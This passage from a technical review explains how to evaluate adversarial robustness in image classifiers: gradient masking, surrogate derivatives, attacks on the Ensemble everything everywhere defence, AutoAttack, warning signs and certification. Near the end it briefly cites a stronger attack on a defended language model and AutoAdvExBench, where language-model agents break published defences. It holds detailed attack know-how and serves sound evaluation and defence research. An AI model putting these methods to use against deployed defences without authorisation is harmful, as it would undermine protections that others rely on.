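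A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. A lower-gain attack may fail because the gain is wrong or because the copy's decision boundary has moved. A query attack may fail because it had too few queries or too small a radius. An evaluator can at least check whether the scores changed between queries. If they did not, the attack received no information, and its failure is almost no evidence of robustness.

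Brendel and Bethge noted that gradient-free attacks and estimated gradients might also succeed against the saturated networks, but they tested only the repaired gradient. SPSA with a small radius might well have failed on their sigmoid network, where most gradients were exactly zero and the scores may have been constant around many images. A label-only attack would have been the safer choice for an attacker without the weights.

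## Where the attacks fail and how to tell masking from robustness

An attacker can repair a gradient badly, repair the wrong part of the network, or repair only one of several faults. In each case the attack fails and the network looks robust.

A surrogate derivative is useful only if it points in roughly the right direction. Suppose a defence inverts each pixel x to 1 − x, then rounds the result to the nearest tenth. The straight-through estimator gives this operation a slope of 1, even though the output falls as x rises. Each update of the attack then tends to lower the loss it is supposed to raise, which a surrogate slope of −1 would fix.

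A partly wrong surrogate wastes some of the attacker's perturbation budget, ε. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of size w, an attack that gets a share q of the signs right shifts the score by εwn(2q − 1). With 60% of the signs right, the shift is a fifth of the maximum, so the attacker needs five times the budget to reach that maximum.

A network can also have several of these faults at once. Suppose the four-pixel classifier rounds each input pixel to the nearest tenth and multiplies its logits by 250. If the attacker uses only the straight-through estimator, the gradient is still zero because the softmax is saturated. It is also zero if the attacker only divides the logits by 250, because the rounding step has no slope. With both repairs, the attacker recovers the gradient (−0.76, 0.38, −1.13, 0.76), and FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes the label. An evaluator who tried the repairs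 one at a time would see no benefit and might conclude that the network is robust.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined several of these faults. Its classifier receives four versions of each image at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, all scaled back up to full size. Each version gets random noise, a small shift and slight changes in contrast and colour. Extra classifiers attached to the hidden layers make their own predictions. The reasoning was that an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car usually leaves the earlier layers still predicting dog.

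A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions:

1. For each layer, subtract its largest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, output the k-th highest score across the layers (the released code uses k = 3).

The class with the largest output wins. The rule stops one overconfident layer from deciding the result, but it also hides information from the attacker. Suppose that after the two subtractions, five layers give the attacker's target class scores of 0, −1, −2, −4 and −5. CrossMax outputs −2, and its gradient carries no information about the layers that scored −1, −4 and −5. If the attacker raises the score of −2 above −1, the layer that scored −1 takes third place and the output stops rising at −1. A plain average would pass the gradient through all five layers at every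 step.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without adversarial training, had robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also found that attacks on the network produced recognisable pictures. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" produced cat-like features. They proposed that a network whose adversarial changes look meaningful to people will also be robust.

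In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of sharp spikes. Fixing the random numbers removed most of the spikes but left a substantial local minimum. Averaging over the randomness smoothed the large-scale shape but left small spikes.

They then attacked a copy of the defence that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, and transferred the perturbations to the original. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

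| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted version of AutoAttack's PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

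Even plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps averaged out some of the randomness. No single repair was enough. Removing CrossMax from the copy reduced accuracy the most on CIFAR-10, but the final adjustments reduced it by another 16 percentage points.

Replacing CrossMax on both passes worked, unlike the same approach against PixelDefend, probably because the copy kept the rest of the defence.

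The recognisable pictures were real, but they were misleading because the attacks that produced them had no limit on the perturbation. A gradient can be informative over long distances and still be useless for perturbations within 8/255. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defence which also had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

They trained the defence with its official code, which gives about 62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reached 72% with larger networks and longer training, but had not released those networks. Nothing suggests that a larger version would withstand the same attack, but nobody has directly shown that the attack breaks one.

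The first version of the attack had a serious bug, which Fort found. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image. After k stages, a pixel could have moved by k × 8/255, and some perturbations were ten times too large. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defence.

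### The standing of adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues write that later attacks have broken almost all empirical defences, with adversarial training the notable exception. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues in 2018, it kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, in line with the original claim. The network was therefore partly robust, although it misclassified more than half of the images under attack.

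Athalye and colleagues argued that the gradients were usable because gradient attacks succeeded on some images and Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking described below. Neither reason is decisive, since a partly masked network can also misclassify some attacked images and pass some checks. Later attacks provide stronger evidence, because they have only slightly lowered the measured accuracy of networks trained this way.

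Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) still use adversarial training as their baseline in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. A small network, ResNet-18, trained on PGD examples keeps 47.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack. A larger one, WideResNet-34-10, keeps 49.8% and 48.2% under the same attacks. The ResNet-18 is about four times as accurate under attack as the Ensemble everything everywhere defense turned out to be.

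Larger networks and more training data have raised robust accuracy considerably. Talluri lists ten leading and older CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies between 43.2% and 71.1%. Even the best one misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under changes that people barely notice.

The method also lowers accuracy on clean images. The WideResNet of Gonçalves and colleagues classifies 87.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the ordinary wide ResNet in the 2018 study reached 95%. The method protects much less on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 has only 16.4% accuracy under AutoAttack.

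The protection also depends on the type of perturbation used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training on maximum-norm examples gives limited robustness under other norms. Talluri attacked the ten networks under three norms and found that their worst result was on average 23.5 percentage points below their maximum-norm result. The size of the gap depends on which budgets one treats as equivalent across norms, but a drop is unsurprising for networks trained against one norm.

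### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is missing adversarial examples. Each relies on comparing two attacks, one of which can do everything the other can and so should do at least as well.

A single-step attack should not beat an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the same single step and stop, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck at a poor local maximum.

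Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can ignore the weights and run the black-box attack. When transferred or gradient-free attacks do better, the white-box attack is following misleading gradients. The masked TRADES networks showed this pattern, with lower accuracy under Square Attack than under PGD.

An attack with no limit on the perturbation should reduce accuracy to zero for any classifier that can predict more than one class, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a lorry. Gomes argues instead that the attacker could turn every pixel grey, but that argument is not quite complete, since a classifier that labels the grey image "cat" is still right about the cats.

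*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a clear failure of this check in a ResNet-20 for election ballots. With a budget of 255/255, which allows any image, the model still had 16% accuracy in one test under an iterative attack with momentum. In another test, FGSM reduced accuracy to 0% but the iterative attacks did not, so two signs of masking appeared together. The iterative attacks used the cross-entropy loss, so a saturated softmax is a plausible cause.

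Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the budget. If adversarial examples fill one part in 100,000 of the permitted region, that many points have a 63% chance of hitting at least one. Random sampling doesn't use the gradient, so an attack with a working gradient should easily find a region of that size.

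Finally, an attack should succeed at least as often with a larger budget, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. But the accuracy of Gomes's network trained on FGSM examples rises from 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 to 88.5% at 16/255, so the larger attack misses adversarial examples that the smaller one finds.

Each sign proves that the attack could have done better, but poor tuning can produce the same pattern as masking.

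### Masked networks that pass

The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence than their presence, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case. One of Gomes's CIFAR-10 networks, for example, was trained normally except for a limit on the size of the gradients used to update the weights. The table compares its accuracy with that of a PGD-trained network and two published defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. The budget is 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

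| Attack | PGD training | Gradient clipping | Feature Scatter | Adversarial Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35.0% | 54.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% |
| PGD | 29.5% | 11.5% | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 61.5% | 70.0% |
| SPSA (gradient-free) | 39.0% | 41.0% | 67.0% | 73.0% |
| PGD, no limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| AutoAttack | 27.5% | 0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The network with gradient clipping passes every check from the list that Gomes ran. PGD beats FGSM, the gradient-free attack is weaker than PGD, a larger budget helps, and the unlimited attack always succeeds. Yet AutoAttack reduces the network's accuracy to zero, so adversarial examples existed for every input on which PGD failed. The checks compare attacks with one another, and if all the attacks are too weak, their order can still look right. SPSA, the gradient-free attack, ran for only 15 steps.

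The two published defences are easier to suspect of gradient masking, because doubling the perturbation budget lowers their accuracy under PGD by only a few points, while the PGD-trained network loses more than two thirds of its accuracy. Feature Scatter still passes the test with no limit on perturbation size.

Gomes therefore added a sign of his own, a large gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under stronger attacks. The network with gradient clipping shows this gap, falling from 54% to 0%. But an ordinary ResNet-18 in the same study falls from 43% to 0%, so a large gap can also occur because a network is undefended and FGSM is a weak attack.

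Gomes also proposed measures that need less compute, such as the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. It is 0.72 for the PGD-trained network, 0.48 for Feature Scatter, 0.12 for the network with gradient clipping, and 0.06 for the ordinary ResNet-18, on which PGD succeeds every time. The measure evidently detects a strongly curved loss, and an evaluator has to interpret it alongside the attack results. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust network for comparison.

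Inspecting a network's design is not enough to tell masking from robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in fully differentiable networks that had no component like JPEG compression. It also tested ensembles that choose a member at random for each prediction. Standard PGD, without averaging over the randomness, broke such an ensemble when its members were trained in the ordinary way, because the same perturbations worked on all of them. The same attack failed against a more diverse ensemble.

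### A disputed case in spiking networks

The signs can also be hard to read when an attack optimises one quantity and the evaluator measures another. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked four spiking networks that detect objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD destroyed the accuracy of one of them, EMS-YOLO, but left most of its detections in place, and nearly all of these were wrong. A stronger attack, AutoAttack's version of PGD (APGD), reduced accuracy slightly less.

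| Attack on EMS-YOLO | Detections removed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, ε = 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps, ε = 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps, ε = 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| APGD, 100 steps, ε = 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

Kang and Baek acknowledge that it looks like masking when a stronger attack does less damage, but they reject that explanation, mainly because transfer attacks were "inert". If masking were the cause, perturbations computed on other networks should have done more damage than those computed from the network's own gradients.

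Poor transfer can also result from a poor surrogate, which weakens the argument. Kang and Baek also judge the transfer by an index that subtracts the percentage of detections lost from the percentage of accuracy lost. Perturbations transferred to EMS-YOLO scored −13 or lower. But direct PGD at 2/255 also scored negative, at −16.3, even though it removed 59% of the accuracy, so a negative score does not mean that an attack was harmless.

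An attack that also disturbs the spiking units' internal potentials affected only EMS-YOLO, which they take as a further sign that its gradients are informative. But the attack changed accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, less than the variation in clean-image accuracy between runs. Their better argument is that longer attacks removed more detections, which would be unlikely if the gradients were useless.

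On a simpler reading of the table, the gradients seem usable and ten steps of PGD were too few. The attack minimises the detector's total confidence in order to remove detections, and accuracy falls as a side effect. The results show the fifth warning sign, because ten steps of PGD removed far fewer detections at 8/255 than at 2/255, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. APGD removed 89% with ten times as many steps, so the shorter attack had fallen well short of what was possible.

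The detector is not robust, because its accuracy collapses under both attacks. It is unclear whether the wrong detections that persist are due to the network or to the attack being short. Kang and Baek leave gradient-free attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work, and either would be more informative than the transfer test.

### AutoAttack and its limits

AutoAttack reduces the number of choices that an evaluator can get wrong. It combines four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

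- APGD with the cross-entropy loss is PGD with momentum and a step size that shrinks when progress stalls.
- APGD with the DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, gets past a saturated softmax.
- FAB looks for the nearest decision boundary instead of the highest loss. It repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and moves towards the closest point on it.
- Square Attack uses no gradients.

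The combination often reveals flaws in a robustness claim that PGD alone would support. Gonçalves and colleagues added a module to adversarially trained networks. The module uses a learned mask to weaken some hidden activations, and they kept it differentiable to avoid obfuscated gradients. The table shows the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two versions of the mask.

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
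|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.5% | 44.3% | 3.2 points |
| With a hard mask (on or off) | 50.1% | 46.8% | 3.3 points |
| With a soft mask | 57.0% | 47.3% | 9.7 points |

The soft mask scores almost seven points higher than the hard one under PGD, but only half a point higher under AutoAttack. Most of its apparent benefit is therefore resistance specifically to PGD, even though its gradients are smoother. The module as a whole still gains three points under AutoAttack, which may be a real improvement.

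A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses in a defence, as happened with Ensemble everything everywhere. Talluri cites Margin Decomposition, an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences by separating the competing terms of the loss. To design an adaptive attack, a researcher has to start from the particular defence and identify which of its parts could mislead the search. The same problem affects language-model defences. Talluri cites a better attack objective that raised the success rate against one defended model from 2% to 50%.

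### Testing the attack instead of the network

An evaluator who doubts an attack can try it on a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test that plants adversarial examples in the defended network. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the evaluator:

1. keeps the trained network but replaces its final layer with a new one;
2. trains this layer so that every test input has a nearby input with a different label;
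3. runs the original attack on the modified network and counts how often it finds such an input.

In practice the new layer has only two classes, and the evaluator adjusts it so that random search does not find the planted examples too easily. Since an adversarial example certainly exists, any failure to find one is due to the attack.

The original attack on Ensemble everything everywhere passed this test on only 60% of inputs, which would have been enough to distrust the reported robustness before anyone had designed a better attack. A perfect score would be less conclusive, because planted examples may be easier to find than the network's own adversarial examples, and replacing the final layer can also remove a fault in that layer, such as logits that saturate the softmax.

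In 2021, Pintor and colleagues proposed indicators of attack failure that detect problems in individual runs. A run may have no gradient to follow, or stop while the loss is still rising. It may also pass through an adversarial example but return a later point that the network classifies correctly. These problems can be addressed, respectively, by using a surrogate derivative, running more steps, and returning the best point instead of the last.

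Smooth progress is not evidence of robustness, however. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the predicted label changed distinguished the networks better. The study covers one small architecture, but its results fit the purpose of such indicators, which is to find broken attacks rather than measure robustness.

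### Certification

These checks can reveal a weak attack, but they cannot prove that no stronger one exists. A certificate can prove this, because it bounds the network's output over the whole permitted region without searching for a perturbation.

For a single unit, the earlier condition ε > |z| / ‖w‖₁ provides a certificate. The saturated unit with an input of 40 can be flipped only with a budget above 0.05, so it is certifiably robust at ε = 0.04 and vulnerable at ε = 0.06. The computed gradient is zero in both cases, but the certificate separates robustness from masking because it depends on the range of values the unit can take rather than its slope.

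In a deeper network, a verifier can compute such a range for every unit, pass the ranges through the activation functions and use them as inputs to the next layer. The ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two hidden units both output x₁, and the next layer subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1. The result is always 0.1. But if x₁ can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, a method that treats the units as independent gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.1. The verifier cannot certify the input, although the input is robust. More exact methods avoid this but need much more computation, and developers can also train networks to have narrow ranges.

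Randomised smoothing works with any classifier but changes what the defender deploys. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, often a thousand or more, and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation of L2 length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, three times the certified radius. The certificate covers a maximum-norm budget of only about 2.7/255. It is also a statistical guarantee, because the defender has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies.

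An attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound, which would otherwise be zero. If a verifier certifies 40% of the test images and the best attack leaves 45% correct, at most 5% of the images are in doubt, however uninformative the gradients are.

Certificates still depend on the verification software being correct, and Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. SoundnessBench applies the idea of planted examples to verification. If a verifier certifies an input that has a known adversarial example, the verifier must be wrong.

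### Can the work be automated?

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, which makes it a natural task for AI agents. A successful attack is also easy to check, because a separate program can confirm that the perturbation is within the budget and that the label is wrong. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, gives language-model agents the code of published defences and asks them to break them. It also includes simplified versions written as exercises. Talluri reports these results:

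| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent on the exercises | 75% | 13% |
| Agent with a stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

The agent that did better on the exercises did worse on the real defences, so success on tidy code is a poor guide to success on research code. The scores date from 2025 and probably understate what a current agent could do, because language models have improved a lot since then.

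Talluri's toolkit, Auto-ART, automates the screening for masking. It measures the average length of the input gradient, the difference between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise, and it flags a network if at least two of these are high. Talluri reports that it detected masking in 11 of 12 known examples (92%). However, he chose the threshold for the gradient length to reach that rate on the same 12 examples, so the figure does not measure how well the method works on new networks.

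Auto-ART's gradient signal is doubtful. It treats an average gradient length above 0.1 as a sign of masking, so a fully saturated network, whose gradients are close to zero, would pass. Gomes measured gradient lengths of 0.02 for both Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, which would also pass, and 0.25 for an undefended network. His measurements may not be on exactly the same scale, but the signal would still rank the undefended network as more likely to be masking than the two defences. Auto-ART's other signals might catch some of these cases, and a quick screen can help an evaluator decide where to look first, but it cannot replace an attack built for the defence in question.
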